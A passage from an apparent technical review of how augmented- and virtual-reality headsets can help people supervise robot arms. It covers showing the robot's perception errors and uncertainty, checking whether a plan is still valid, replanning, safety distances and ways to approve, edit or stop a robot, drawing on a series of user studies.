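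These results measure only understanding, since nobody had to stop Pepper from acting on what it couldn't see. A field-of-view display also marks only the area where the camera could detect objects. A box inside that area may still be hidden from the camera or missed.

*Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues, 2025) tested displays of a robot's field of view for people working in a different area from the robot. Participants used the robot's arm to find six scattered cubes, inspect them and sort them into two bins. In AR, the headset showed a virtual copy of the robot on a real table in front of the participant, while in VR the table was virtual too. Both showed the area visible to the camera on the robot's arm. A third condition showed only video from that camera and an external one, with marks on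 the detected cubes.

The researchers analysed data from 20 participants, who took an average of 3 minutes 57 seconds in AR, 4 minutes 15 seconds in VR and 4 minutes 16 seconds with video alone. AR was significantly faster than both, but VR was no faster than video, even though it also showed the camera's field of view. The advantage of AR may therefore have come mostly from participants seeing a real table and their own bodies. Participants wanted the display to mark the areas the camera had already searched and to keep showing cubes that had left its view. The study measured how quickly people fixed an error, but not whether they could spot one, because the robot had already halted and the researchers had told participants what was wrong.

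### Correcting what the robot has missed

In *Happily Error After* (2023), Wozniak, Stower and colleagues asked people to find a robot's perception error as well as fix it. A toy hammer, screwdriver and banana lay on a table in front of a robot arm, and the researchers made the software miss one of them in every trial. Participants compared the virtual objects with live video and added the missing one to the virtual scene. They watched a virtual arm pick it up, then sent the motion to the real arm. Fifty-six people did this four times in VR and four times with a screen, mouse and keyboard, and the first trial with each interface was practice.

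In the practice trial, people took 81 seconds to add the missing object in VR and 35 seconds on the screen. They then got faster with VR but not with the screen. Over the remaining trials, the time to add the object did not differ significantly overall, but people were faster in VR at the next step, positioning the object and starting the virtual arm. They also added the object fewer times in VR. Participants strongly preferred VR. Placement accuracy did not differ significantly, although some participants described VR as more precise.

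Both interfaces showed the detected objects, so the experiment compared two ways of displaying the robot's perception but did not test whether displaying it helps. Every trial also had exactly one missing object, so participants had good reason to look for it. At the bench, by contrast, the model might be correct for hours before the software missed a box.

Participants also made unnecessary corrections. Many moved objects that the software had already detected, and many tried to rotate them, although the robot did not need the rotation to pick them up. Wozniak and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to tell what counted as an error because the virtual objects did not look exactly like the real ones. A supervisor has the same difficulty with an outline that is 1 cm out of place, because that error may be harmless when the robot is moving a large box but serious when it is gripping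 a small part.

A correction can also improve the robot's later performance. In *iTeach* (Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues, 2024), a HoloLens 2 display drawn over the scene shows how the robot's vision software has divided it into objects. When the wearer sees two objects merged or one missing, they spread the objects out while a camera records, then label them using gaze and voice. The system uses the recording to retrain the software, which takes 15 to 25 minutes in all. After the software was trained on data from up to 30 scenes, its score for separating objects in cluttered scenes rose from 26.1 to 80.7 out of 100.

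In a separate test, a robot succeeded in 72 of 100 pick-and-place attempts with retrained vision software, compared with 65 before retraining, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One experienced operator collected all the training data. In a study, 12 other people labeled objects accurately, but the study did not compare how many errors they noticed with and without the overlay.

### Ways to draw uncertainty

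An outline shows only the software's best estimate. If the software also calculates how far off that estimate might be, the headset can show this in several ways.

*Fading* means drawing a box more faintly when the robot is less sure of it. It takes up no extra space, but supervisors can easily overlook the faint boxes, which are the ones they most need to check.

*Spread* draws the range of places where the box could be, for example as a circle. If the errors in the two horizontal directions are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation *σ*, a circle that contains the true position 95 per cent of the time has a radius of

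*r* = *σ* · √(−2 ln 0.05) ≈ 2.45 *σ*

With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the centre of the box could be almost 2.5 cm from its estimated position, so a path that clears the outline by 2 cm is less safe than it looks.

*Marked regions* show where the map is unreliable, such as part of the bench the camera has not seen recently. *Perceiving uncertainty*, a pilot study, applies this idea to sea-floor maps that people use to plan routes for underwater vehicles.

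The last option is *a request to check*, such as "Is there one box here or two?" This gives the supervisor a definite task, but it interrupts them, and the software has to choose the right moment to ask.

A robot can also show its uncertainty through touch. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) describes a touch display on the robot's arm. As a person guides the arm through a task, the display conveys how uncertain the robot is at each position, so the person can reteach the part where it is uncertain.

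Whichever form designers choose, they have to specify what is uncertain. The software may classify an object as a box with 99 per cent confidence while its estimate of the box's position is uncertain by 5 cm. A supervisor who sees only the label "99%" may then assume that the position is just as certain.

### When a confidence value helps

A confidence value is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the software is right:

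P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Confidence values need to be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten detections marked 90 per cent should be correct, but calibration alone is not enough. If the software is right 70 per cent of the time and labels every detection "70%", its values are perfectly calibrated but don't show a supervisor which detections to check.

The supervisor also needs to know what to do at each confidence level, which a figure such as "85%" doesn't show by itself. Suppose that checking a box takes 5 seconds and reveals any error, while a failed grasp wastes 60 seconds. Checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent, so the supervisor should check any detection with confidence below about 92 per cent. If a failure could injure the worker, the threshold would be much higher.

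*Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) examined how people act on a robot's confidence. Thirty-six people packed pill boxes with a robot arm and decided whether each package was ready to ship or needed more testing. The arm conveyed its confidence that its own box was not defective. For half the participants, a phone mounted on the arm showed this as a group of 100 small icons, with more lit for higher confidence. For the others, the arm hesitated over the box and moved more slowly when its confidence was low.

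Participants shipped fewer packages when the robot showed less confidence. Out of ten packages, they shipped an average of 8.4 when it was always fully confident, 7.2 when it was mostly 90 to 99 per cent confident and 1.9 when it was mostly 15 to 25 per cent confident. The researchers counted shipping as correct only at 100 per cent, because a defective pill could do serious harm, but most participants evidently accepted a lower threshold.

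The form of the signal also changed their decisions. People who watched the arm hesitate shipped an average of 7.0 packages out of ten, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the icons. When the robot was fully confident, 12 of the 18 people in the hesitation group correctly shipped all ten, as did 7 of the 18 in the icon group. At the other confidence levels, however, shipping more packages was wrong, so the higher average may reflect greater willingness to ship rather than better judgement. Schömbs and colleagues had no group without a confidence signal, so their results show that the signal influenced people's decisions but not that it improved them.

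Research on other kinds of AI suggests that people need more than a measure of uncertainty. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn combined uncertainty displays with guidance on what an AI decision aid could do. The guidance significantly improved people's ability to rely on their own judgement when they should, and to some extent improved the joint performance of person and AI. For the bench, such guidance might include a note that the camera often merges boxes that touch, so the supervisor would know where to look.

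An outline is more useful than a confidence value in one way: the supervisor can check it against the real object. In Newbury and colleagues' experiment, the software had no information about the shift the researchers had added. A confidence value calculated from the camera's view of the markers could have stayed high while the arm moved toward an empty spot, but the wireframe was visibly in the wrong place.

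### Who is in control

The control mode determines what the robot will respond to. The arm may be acting on its own, waiting for approval, following a person's hand or holding still because a safety sensor has detected someone. Some of these modes can look identical. For example, an arm that has stopped on command should stay still until the supervisor releases it, but one that has paused because it detected a worker may start again as soon as the worker steps back.

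The same action can also have different effects in different modes. In the handover experiment, the planned grasp followed the cube as the person moved it before the voice command. After the command, the grasp stayed fixed, so moving the cube could make the gripper miss it. A label or colour change could make that switch obvious.

Experiments on mode switching have mostly looked at when people take over from a robot. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that drops in a robot's reliability changed how often and when people switched its autonomy mode. In a 2013 follow-up, participants had to guide the robot along a route without hitting anything while doing other tasks, and their pay depended on their performance. Some of them received feedback about the robot's confidence.

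Yanco, who co-wrote that follow-up, summarises its result in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans*. Feedback led to a better strategy for dividing control between person and robot, but also increased workload and the number of mode switches. It made no difference to trust. The 16 people who received feedback were 22 years old on average, while the 12 in the experiment without it averaged 37, so age may explain some of the differences.

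Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This would spare the supervisor constant reassurance, but it works only if the software can detect the failure. A display that followed this rule would have stayed blank with the shifted cube.

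## When a robot's plan is valid and when it lapses

A plan is valid if the robot can still carry it out safely and suitably in the world as it is now. Even if the camera finds every box and the headset draws the path in the right place, a plan can become invalid after the software finishes it, because the worker may move something. Validity depends on the plan, the model of the world used to check it, and the time of the check.

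For collisions, the relation has an exact form. As in the swept-volume formula, *A*(*q*(*s*)) is the space the arm fills at time *s*, and the motion ends at time *T*. If obstacles fill the space *O*(*M*) in a model *M*, the plan is collision-free in *M* at time *t* if

*A*(*q*(*s*)) ∩ *O*(*M*) = ∅ for all *s* from *t* to *T*

which means that the arm and the obstacles never overlap from now on. Only the rest of the motion counts, so a box that the worker puts down behind the arm leaves the plan valid. *M* can be the software's model or the real bench, and the same plan may pass in one and fail in the other.

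A plan is stale if it was valid when the software made it but a later change has made it invalid. A plan that ran through an undetected box from the start is wrong but not stale. The two problems need different remedies, because a new camera image should expose a stale plan but may miss the same box again.

### Five tests of a plan

A plan can pass any of the first four tests below and still fail the next.

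1. *The joints can do it.* Every angle, speed and acceleration is within the arm's limits. A direct sweep from the part to the tray can pass this test and fail the next because it runs through a box in the software's model.
2. *It is collision-free in the robot's model.* A route round that box passes. It fails the next test if a second box, hidden from the camera behind the first, stands in the way.
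3. *It is collision-free in the real world.* Suppose there is no second box, but the worker has slid the tray 20 cm along the bench since the camera last saw it. The arm will hit nothing on its way, but it will let go of the part over bare bench.
4. *The model is still current.* Now the tray and boxes are where the model places them, but the arm will stop with its elbow over the box that the worker has come to fetch.
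5. *It suits the people and the task.* A slower route behind the boxes might pass this test as well.

A plan can fail the fourth test without being dangerous. For example, if the worker has taken a box away, the arm takes an unnecessary detour around the empty space.

Planning software can run the first two tests by itself. The third needs a check that doesn't rely on the planner's model, such as a supervisor looking at the bench. The fourth needs a record of when the camera last saw each object. The fifth usually needs a person, because the planner has no data on what the worker is about to do. A preview without a warning may therefore mean only that the plan has passed the first two tests.

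### How software rechecks a plan

*plan_execution.cpp* (Sucan, 2012) is the part of MoveIt that monitors a motion in progress. While the arm moves, it checks 100 times a second for changes to the planning scene, MoveIt's model of the world. If the scene has changed, it tests the remaining waypoints for collisions. As soon as one fails, it stops the arm and returns an error code indicating that a change in the environment has invalidated the plan.

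The software rechecks the plan only when the scene changes, which may be far less often than 100 times a second. If the camera updates the scene twice a second, the software rechecks the plan at most twice a second. A new box that the camera can't see triggers no recheck. The check covers the waypoints but not the motion between them. It also leaves out the safety padding that a planner can add around the arm, so a near miss counts as valid. The software estimates from the elapsed time which waypoints remain, so if the arm has fallen behind schedule, the check can skip a stretch that the arm still has to cover.

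After stopping the arm, MoveIt replans only if its settings allow it, up to a set number of attempts. Sucan's code has no step for consulting a person before the arm moves again, although a developer could add one. A supervisor who approved a route in front of the boxes may therefore see the arm pause and then take an unapproved route behind them.

Mobile robots often replan more freely. *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid* describes one configuration of Nav2, a navigation package. The robot checks at most once a second whether it needs a new path. It computes one if the old path becomes invalid, the goal changes or 10 seconds have passed without a new path. If it can't make progress, it tries clearing its obstacle map, turning on the spot, waiting five seconds and backing up 30 cm. It retries the whole task up to six times before reporting a failure.

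Nav2's *IsPathValid* counts a path as valid if the map shows no obstacle along it. By default, unknown space does not count as an obstacle, so a path through a corner that no sensor has covered passes. The check can also return where along the path the robot would collide. It stops at the first collision by default, but a setting makes it report them all, which would let a headset mark only the blocked stretches.

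Some robot software doesn't replan an arm's motion. Viam's *Replanning behavior by method* describes each arm move in its software as "single-shot". Where the software does replan, the planner can receive data during a motion only from sensors that the user has set up as obstacle detectors.

### Stop, replan or ask

When a check fails, stopping is the safest immediate response for most arms, but it leaves the job unfinished. Replanning keeps the robot working but makes the preview out of date. Asking the supervisor keeps a person in charge but takes time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, matches the response to the failure: local correction for small offsets, replanning for changed targets, and asking a person when the instruction is unclear. It adds that response time determines which failures the robot can still correct. If the arm will reach a box in two seconds and the supervisor needs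 four seconds to answer, the arm has to stop before the software prompts the supervisor.

Many changes in a robot's surroundings do not require it to replan. In 2007, Fritz and McIlraith criticised the practice of abandoning a plan whenever the world differed from what was predicted, because replanning was often unnecessary. They studied how to monitor whether a plan is still optimal, which is different from whether it is valid. For example, a planned detour round a box is still valid after the box is removed, but it is no longer the best route.

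*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this kind of distinction when a robot discovers something new. If the robot has to put a mug in a container and finds a phone in the mug's place, it has to move the phone, but a phone anywhere else doesn't affect the plan. While an AI model works out the extra steps, the robot continues with actions that the discovery doesn't affect. The system completed 92.1 per cent of simulated tasks, 47.1 percentage points more than the four designs the researchers compared it with. It also records where and when it last saw each object, which is the information required for the fourth test. A headset could use this record to show "last seen 40 seconds ago" beside the tray, but the researchers tested the robot's performance, not a display.

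A revised plan can be out of date by the time it arrives. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that keeps working while its planner computes a revision from an earlier observation. When the revision is ready, the software removes steps the robot has already completed and opening steps that don't fit what the gripper is holding. To avoid constant interruptions, the planner may interrupt an action only if it has observed the scene at least three seconds after the action began, and only once per object. A headset would have to show the trimmed plan, or the supervisor would think the robot was about to repeat finished work.

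Frequent switching between routes also causes problems. In *Feedback Required*, a discussion among Nav2's users and developers, one participant describes a robot that takes a second route when a person or shopping cart briefly blocks the first, then switches back when the first is clear. This wastes energy and looks awkward, and a supervisor has to check a new preview after each switch.

One way to show a change of plan is to draw the old and new paths together. In Tornberg and colleagues' AR display, a green line marks the mobile robot's overall route, which the software computes once, and a blue line marks the short-range path, which it recomputes continuously. If someone steps into the route, the blue line should bend away from the green one. For the arm, the display shows a translucent copy in the final pose, which disappears after a delay based on the planned motion. If the arm stopped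 halfway, the copy would presumably still disappear on schedule, leaving no sign that the motion was unfinished.

In 2019, Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, examined when a robot should ask. They score a path on objectives such as speed and distance from obstacles, and collect the scores in a list **O**. A second list, **h**, holds the importance that the person gives to each objective. The match between them is

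match = (**h** · **O**) / (|**h**| |**O**|)

which equals 1 when the path balances the objectives in the proportions the person wants. Suppose the supervisor at the bench gives speed a weight of 0.2 and clearance a weight of 0.8, and the path scores 0.3 and 0.9. The match is 0.997. If the worker then puts a box close to the path but not in it, the clearance score might drop to 0.3 and the match to 0.86. The plan is still collision-free, but the software has a reason to ask for approval again. This gives it a partial version of the fifth test. The measure has a blind spot, however. If both scores fall by half, the match stays the same even though the path has become worse in every respect.

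Fifty people recruited online looked at still images of a simulated robot that had stopped to ask whether it should change its path. They rated their satisfaction with being asked from 1 (extremely satisfied) to 5 (extremely dissatisfied). The average was 2.93 when the robot asked at regular intervals, 2.07 when the match had deteriorated and 1.86 when another route around the obstacles had become available. People were significantly less satisfied with regular prompts than with either of the other two. The robot had already detected the change and drawn both paths, so the ratings show when people welcome a question, but not whether they would have noticed the outdated plan themselves.

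*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes an earlier experiment in which more frequent prompts to consider a new plan raised workload and lowered overall system performance. When operators could set the rate themselves, most changed it.

### The gap between checks

Any of these responses can begin only after a check has failed. Hoang, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation*, used a replanner that ran 0.75 times a second, which leaves 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 seconds between runs. In that time, a person or an arm covers

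distance = speed / checks per second

The safety standard ISO 13855 sets a speed of 1.6 m/s for a walking person, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At that speed, and with a slow arm moving at 0.25 m/s, the distances are:

| Checks per second | Time between checks | Person walks | Arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.33 s | 2.1 m | 0.33 m |
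| 1 | 1 s | 1.6 m | 0.25 m |
| 10 | 0.1 s | 16 cm | 2.5 cm |

At half a metre per second, the bench arm would cover 67 cm in 1.33 seconds, more than three-quarters of its reach. These are worst cases, because the average wait after a change is half the interval, but they leave out the time needed to detect the person and stop the arm.

ISO 13855 includes those delays in the distance *S* that a sensor's detection boundary must keep from the hazard:

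*S* = *K* · *T* + *C*

*K* is the person's speed, *T* is the total time the system needs to stop, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. If a check every 1.33 seconds were the only protection, and the arm needed another 0.3 seconds to stop, *S* would be 2.6 m plus *C*, so the worker could not come near the bench while the arm was moving. With ten checks a second and the same stopping time, *S* would fall to 0.64 m plus *C*.

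Protective systems run separately from the planner and much faster. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes one that recomputes a stop zone around each link of the robot every 0.1 seconds and enlarges it as the robot speeds up. The resulting stops added 11 per cent to production time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional safety standards require such a calculation to include worst-case software times rather than typical ones.

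A headset that gets its information from the planner's checks has the same gap. If the planner checks every 1.33 seconds, the headset may keep showing a path as clear for up to 1.33 seconds after the worker steps into it. A supervisor who watches the graphics instead of the worker could notice that the path is blocked later than someone without a headset.

### Barriers that follow a person

Hoang and colleagues tested their system with 13 people, six of whom had never programmed a robot. Each participant set eight waypoints for a robot arm, as if it were smoothing a sheet of material. While the arm moved, the participant put a toolbox in its workspace, placed a virtual barrier around the toolbox to keep the arm away, and photographed a code with a handheld device. Everyone did this once with a HoloLens 2 and once with RViz on a monitor, and the researchers varied the order.

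With the headset, a translucent blue cylinder surrounded the participant and moved with them, and the software treated it as an obstacle. If the cylinder crossed the part of the path the arm was following, the arm stopped until the software found a new route. If it crossed a later part, the software changed that part without stopping the arm. Participants could also place virtual boxes and spheres around objects. On the monitor, there was no cylinder, and participants could place obstacle shapes with the mouse, but nothing made the arm avoid these shapes.

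An experimenter stopped the arm whenever it hit something or was about to, which happened about once or twice per participant with the monitor and never with the headset. Participants also finished significantly sooner with the headset, and all 13 preferred it for programming the robot.

The experiment can't show how much of this safety came from the display. The cylinder would have worked just as well if it had been invisible, because its effect depended on the headset's position and the replanner. A badge that tracked the worker's position could send the arm the same information without a headset. Some participants still worried that the arm would hit them, and the researchers suggest that they may not have seen the faint cylinder clearly. Separating the display's effect from the barrier's would take at least two more conditions, one with the headset's graphics but no moving barrier, and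 one with the moving barrier and the monitor.

The display more plausibly explains part of the result. On the monitor, some participants misplaced the protective shape, and the arm then hit the real object. Placing the shape directly around the toolbox should make that mistake less likely, which would help a plan that passes the second test to pass the third. The researchers did not report how many of the stops this mistake caused. The difference in completion time is not independent evidence, because each collision added replanning time.

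The stops also measured the experimenter's decisions, not the participants'. Nobody asked participants to watch for a stale plan or to stop the arm, and Hoang and colleagues did not count how often the software stopped it in the headset condition. The study is good evidence that a robot, at least a slow arm, can avoid a person when it has information about their position, but it provides little evidence about whether a supervisor can oversee a robot better.

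### Feasible but unsuitable plans

The fifth test is the main subject of *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that reports no experiment. Grubert and colleagues argue that planners optimise for things like reach, efficiency and avoiding collisions, while people also judge a motion by comfort, access, timing and what others are about to do. These considerations change with the situation, so nobody can program them all in advance. In one scenario, a robot supports a patient's leg while a nurse changes a dressing. A motion that touches nobody can still pass too close to the patient's face or block the nurse's access to the wound.

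The researchers derive six design dimensions from this scenario and two others, one with a person supervising several arms and one with a worker sharing an assembly job with a robot.

| Dimension | What the display should make clear | Example on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action possibilities | What the person and robot can do together | Where the worker could hand the arm a part |
| Socio-physical constraints | Limits other than collisions | The space the worker needs to get at the boxes |
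| Uncertainty and plan validity | Which assumptions behind the plan are doubtful | A stretch of path outside the camera's view |
| Multimodal control and correction | How the software has interpreted speech, gaze or gestures | Which tray it took "that one" to mean |
| Roles, handover and accountability | Who may command, approve or stop the robot | That the supervisor has to approve, not the worker |
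| Anticipatory recovery | Conflicts, early enough to prevent them | The arm and the worker heading for the same box |

Grubert and colleagues want a display of plan validity to show people where they need to look or decide, which is more useful than an abstract confidence value. They suggest drawing a path less distinctly where the plan relies on incomplete sensing, and asking for approval again after the surroundings change. They also want each approval to specify what it covers, such as one trajectory, a target or a limited period. Approving a route in front of some boxes would then not authorise a route behind them.

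Both suggestions have drawbacks. A faded stretch of path is as easy to overlook as a faded outline. Requiring renewed approval could produce many requests. If the worker changes something on the bench every two minutes, a supervisor would have to give 240 approvals in an eight-hour shift. If only one change in ten affects the rest of the arm's motion, and the software requests approval only for those, the number falls to 24. But that filter relies on the software's own model, so it would not prompt the supervisor about a box the camera had missed. The paper does not settle when a system should interrupt, update the plan quietly or ask.

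The researchers accept that ordinary screens can show a robot's state or uncertainty, and they expect headsets to have an advantage mainly where position matters. A light or a sound may be enough to signal that a plan has lapsed, and a headset is better used to show which part of the path has lapsed.

They propose tests that come closer to supervision than most existing experiments. One would show people plans that are feasible but inappropriate, and measure how many they detect, how accurately they decide and how quickly they respond. Another would invalidate a plan or change the operator partway through, then measure whether the team recovers. They also recommend long-term studies, because people may attend to warnings at first and later ignore them.

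### Whether people notice a stale plan

No published experiment appears to have invalidated an approved plan while the robot was carrying it out and measured whether a supervisor wearing a headset noticed. Studies of plan checking mostly stop before the robot moves. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), for example, people predicted whether a plan would succeed, using either a video of the plan in a reconstructed scene or views of the robot's map. The handover experiment by Newbury and colleagues included a form of stale plan, since moving the cube after the voice command made the fixed grasp wrong, but the participants moved it themselves.

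*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people noticed sudden changes around them while a headset displayed a robot's planned path. Thirty people worked through an obstacle course with a robot dog in a mock search and rescue. Half saw the robot's position and the next 4.5 m of its path through a Magic Leap 2 headset, and the other half saw the same information on a phone. The researchers paused the task three times, blanked the view and asked participants about the robot and their surroundings. One pause came just after a remote-controlled car had unexpectedly driven across the participant's route.

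At that point, 13 of the 15 people with the headset could say where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone. The headset did not reliably help people understand or predict what the robot would do. It also did not significantly improve answers to any of the nine questions about the surroundings, including those about the car. Headset users looked at the map less than phone users looked at the phone, but the researchers conclude that the graphics in the room took up the freed attention. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

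The result is a concern for the bench, where plans usually go stale because the surroundings change. But the robot dog's path stayed correct throughout, and participants never had to decide whether to stop it. In a direct test, the supervisor would approve a preview, and an assistant would then move a box while the arm was travelling, without updating the software's model. The box would end up in the arm's path in some runs and somewhere harmless in others. Without the harmless moves, a supervisor who stopped the arm every time anything moved would get a perfect score.

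## Correcting and stopping a robot

What a supervisor can do about a faulty plan depends on whether the robot arm has started to move and on which commands its software accepts. A supervisor who sees a planned route pass through a box can drag part of the route upwards while the arm waits. Once the arm is swinging towards the box, a stop is probably the only command that will work in time.

### Six ways to intervene

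| Act | Example on the bench | What the headset must show | What the robot must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Let the arm take the previewed route | The exact motion the controller will run | A go command for that motion and no other |
| Reject | Refuse the route and ask for another | The whole motion, then a sign that the software has dropped it | A refusal, after which it stays still |
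| Edit | Raise one waypoint above a box | The waypoints, and the new motion after the change | Changed waypoints or goals, which it rechecks |
| Add a constraint | Block off the space the worker needs | The edges of the blocked space, and the route that results | An extra obstacle in its model of the world |
| Take over | Guide the arm clear by hand | Who controls the arm, and how close it is to its limits | Direct commands, with its own plan suspended |
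| Stop | Halt the arm as it nears a box | The next few seconds of motion, and whether the stop worked | A halt at any moment, whatever it is doing |

Approving and rejecting take the least effort, but a rejection gives the planner no information about what was wrong. In Rosen and colleagues' system, the wearer says "move" to approve a plan or asks for another with the same goal. Because the planner works from random postures, the next route will almost certainly be different, but it may have the same fault. If half of the planner's routes pass over the box that the worker wants, the supervisor will see two previews on average, including the first acceptable one. If nine in ten do, the average is ten previews, or about two minutes at 12 seconds each. An edit or a constraint takes longer to make but addresses the fault directly.

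Software can also accept a correction that has no effect on the robot's motion. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object, the policies they tested mostly kept reaching for the old one. An "instruction received" message in a headset would have been accurate but misleading. Supervisors need to see the resulting motion before they rely on a correction.

### Confirming, altering or denying a plan in VR

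*Semi-Autonomous Planning and Visualization in Virtual Reality* (LeMasurier, Allspaw and Yanco, 2021) describes a system that lets the user confirm, alter or deny a robot's plan. It works with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and Valkyrie, NASA's humanoid robot. The user stands in a virtual reconstruction of the robot's surroundings and places copies of its gripper where the real gripper should go. Each copy has a number showing its place in the sequence and a slider that sets how far the gripper should open on arrival. The planner then computes a motion through these points, and a turquoise copy of the robot performs it beside a second copy that mirrors the real robot.

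The researchers added this step because their earlier interface had no preview. In its direct-control mode, the robot copied the user's arm movements as they happened, which was fast but left no chance to correct a problem beforehand. The software that computed the joint angles sometimes put the arm in an odd posture or moved it needlessly close to an obstacle. To pick up an object, the user also had to switch direct control on to approach it, off to close the gripper, and on again to move away.

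Colours show the user which part of a plan to alter. A waypoint turns orange if it is further from the robot than the length of the arm, and red if the planner fails to reach it. A status line gives the number of the waypoint where planning failed. The orange warning depends only on distance, so a waypoint with an impossible orientation keeps its normal colour until the planner rejects it.

In this interface, the slider on a waypoint changes the plan, but a similar slider on the virtual robot's gripper immediately commands the real gripper. A user who confused the two could make the robot drop a part while trying to edit a future step. A supervisor at the bench would need the controls that change the plan to look clearly different from those that move the robot.

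The 2021 paper describes the system and leaves its evaluation to a later study. *Comparing a 2D Keyboard and Mouse Interface to Virtual Reality* (LeMasurier, Tukpah and colleagues, 2024) tests a VR planning interface against a desktop one modelled on those used in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which teams operated humanoid robots remotely. Participants were better at driving the robot and handling objects with the keyboard and mouse, but the robot collided with its surroundings less often in VR. The researchers recommend the desktop interface where the risk is low and performance matters most, and VR where a collision could do real harm.

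That result favours VR for a supervisor, whose main job is to prevent mistakes. But people may have had fewer collisions either because they spotted bad plans in the preview and altered them, or because they placed better waypoints to begin with. Only the first explanation would show that VR helps people correct a robot.

### Blocking off part of the workspace

ERUPT, the toolkit by Ngui and colleagues, lets a user influence the robot's plan by adding a virtual obstacle. In one demonstration, the user places a virtual robot on the same table as a real one, creates a virtual block, and drags the gripper to a goal. The planner finds a path around the block, and the user checks that the path keeps an acceptable distance before sending it to the real arm. Ngui and colleagues suggest putting such a block in a no-go zone, where someone will later place a real object, or where a person is likely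 to be.

At the bench, the supervisor could put a block over the space that the worker needs to reach the boxes. The block stays in the planning scene, so every later plan has to avoid it until someone removes it. A waypoint that the supervisor moves by hand belongs to only one trajectory, and a new plan may not include it. If the supervisor forgets to remove the block, the arm will keep making a detour after the worker has left. A block that is too large may leave the planner with no route.

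Blocks are also easier to use before the motion than during it. ERUPT cannot efficiently resize an object in the planner's model, so it deletes the old one and adds a new one. The model may briefly contain neither, which is harmless while the arm waits for approval but could matter if the arm were replanning as it moved. Ngui and colleagues list planning around moving objects and human correction of trajectories as future work. Their evidence is demonstrations, which show that the planner responds to the blocks but not that people put them in the right places.

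ERUPT's control panel has a "Stop Replay" button that ends the preview. A supervisor beside a moving arm might press it in a hurry, expecting the arm to stop.

### Editing waypoints

In *End-User Robot Programming Using Mixed Reality*, Gadre, Rosen and colleagues measured how quickly people could create and edit a robot's motion. Twenty people programmed a Baxter robot both with a HoloLens and with a monitor, keyboard and mouse. In the first task, they placed waypoints so that the arm would pick up a cube, lift it over a wall and put it on a platform. In the second, they adapted that program to a new starting position for the cube and extended it so that the arm would also carry a second cube over a wall twice as high to another platform.

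| | Headset | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, first task | 132.5 s | 189.4 s |
| Average time, adapted task | 145.3 s | 264.0 s |
| People who completed both tasks | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The headset cut the time by 30 per cent in the first task and 45 per cent in the second, so it seems to have helped at least as much with changing a motion as with creating one. Participants also reported a lower workload with the headset.

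The second task resembles correction, because participants started with a motion that was no longer right. But the experimenters had told them what had changed, so they didn't have to find the problem. The scoring also hid the errors that would matter most to a supervisor. Participants had up to five attempts at each task, an attempt failed if the arm hit a wall, and the researchers recorded the best successful time. Someone who drove the arm into the wall four times before succeeding could get the same score as someone who succeeded on the first attempt. The results do not include the number of failed attempts.

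*Design and Evaluation of an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display Interface* (Chan, Hanks and colleagues, 2022) studied a manufacturing task that people and robots could share. Workers who make large carbon-fibre parts have to smooth a membrane over a mould, which can mean climbing over scaffolding to reach the middle. In the laboratory version, 26 people coloured lines on a whiteboard over a mould 1.6 m wide, and a robot arm could draw some of the lines for them. With a HoloLens, participants looked at a spot and said "set point", repeated this along the line, and then said "execute". With a joystick, they drove the arm to each point and pressed a button.

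| Condition | Average time |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 299 s |
| Joystick, robot does half the lines | 244 s |
| Headset, robot does half the lines | 181 s |
| Joystick, person chooses the division | 209 s |
| Headset, person chooses the division | 148 s |

The headset was significantly faster than the joystick in both pairs of conditions. When people could choose, they gave the robot 85 per cent of the lines with the headset and 76 per cent with the joystick. Everyone worked alone first and chose how to divide the work last, so practice may explain some of the improvement down the table. It should not explain the gap between headset and joystick, because the researchers varied their order. However, the joystick was at a disadvantage because the arm had to travel to every waypoint while the participant was setting it. Pointing at a spot on a tablet would save that time too.

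Participants rated the headset as excellent for novelty on a standard questionnaire. Its scores for dependability, which covers how predictable and controllable a system feels, were below average or bad against the questionnaire's benchmark. The joystick scored slightly higher, but the differences between conditions were not significant. Low dependability would be a serious weakness in a tool for stopping a robot arm, though it may be tolerable in one for drawing lines.

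Both experiments measured programming speed, and neither required participants to find and correct a mistake the robot had made. Wozniak and colleagues' participants corrected a robot's error, but every trial contained one. Newbury and colleagues' participants moved the cube instead of changing the robot's plan. In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, people using the headset identified bad plans but did not correct them, and the researchers did not evaluate the part of their system that lets the wearer adjust the goal. Of these results, the number of collisions in the 2024 comparison comes closest to measuring how well people correct plans, but it does not separate correction from planning.

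### How far the arm travels before it stops

Stopping an arm in motion takes several stages, and the arm keeps moving during all of them. The times below are assumed, to illustrate the calculation for an arm moving at half a metre per second.

| Stage | Assumed time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The headset displays the danger | 0.1 s | 5 cm |
| The supervisor notices it | 0.6 s | 30 cm |
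| The supervisor decides to stop the arm | 0.5 s | 25 cm |
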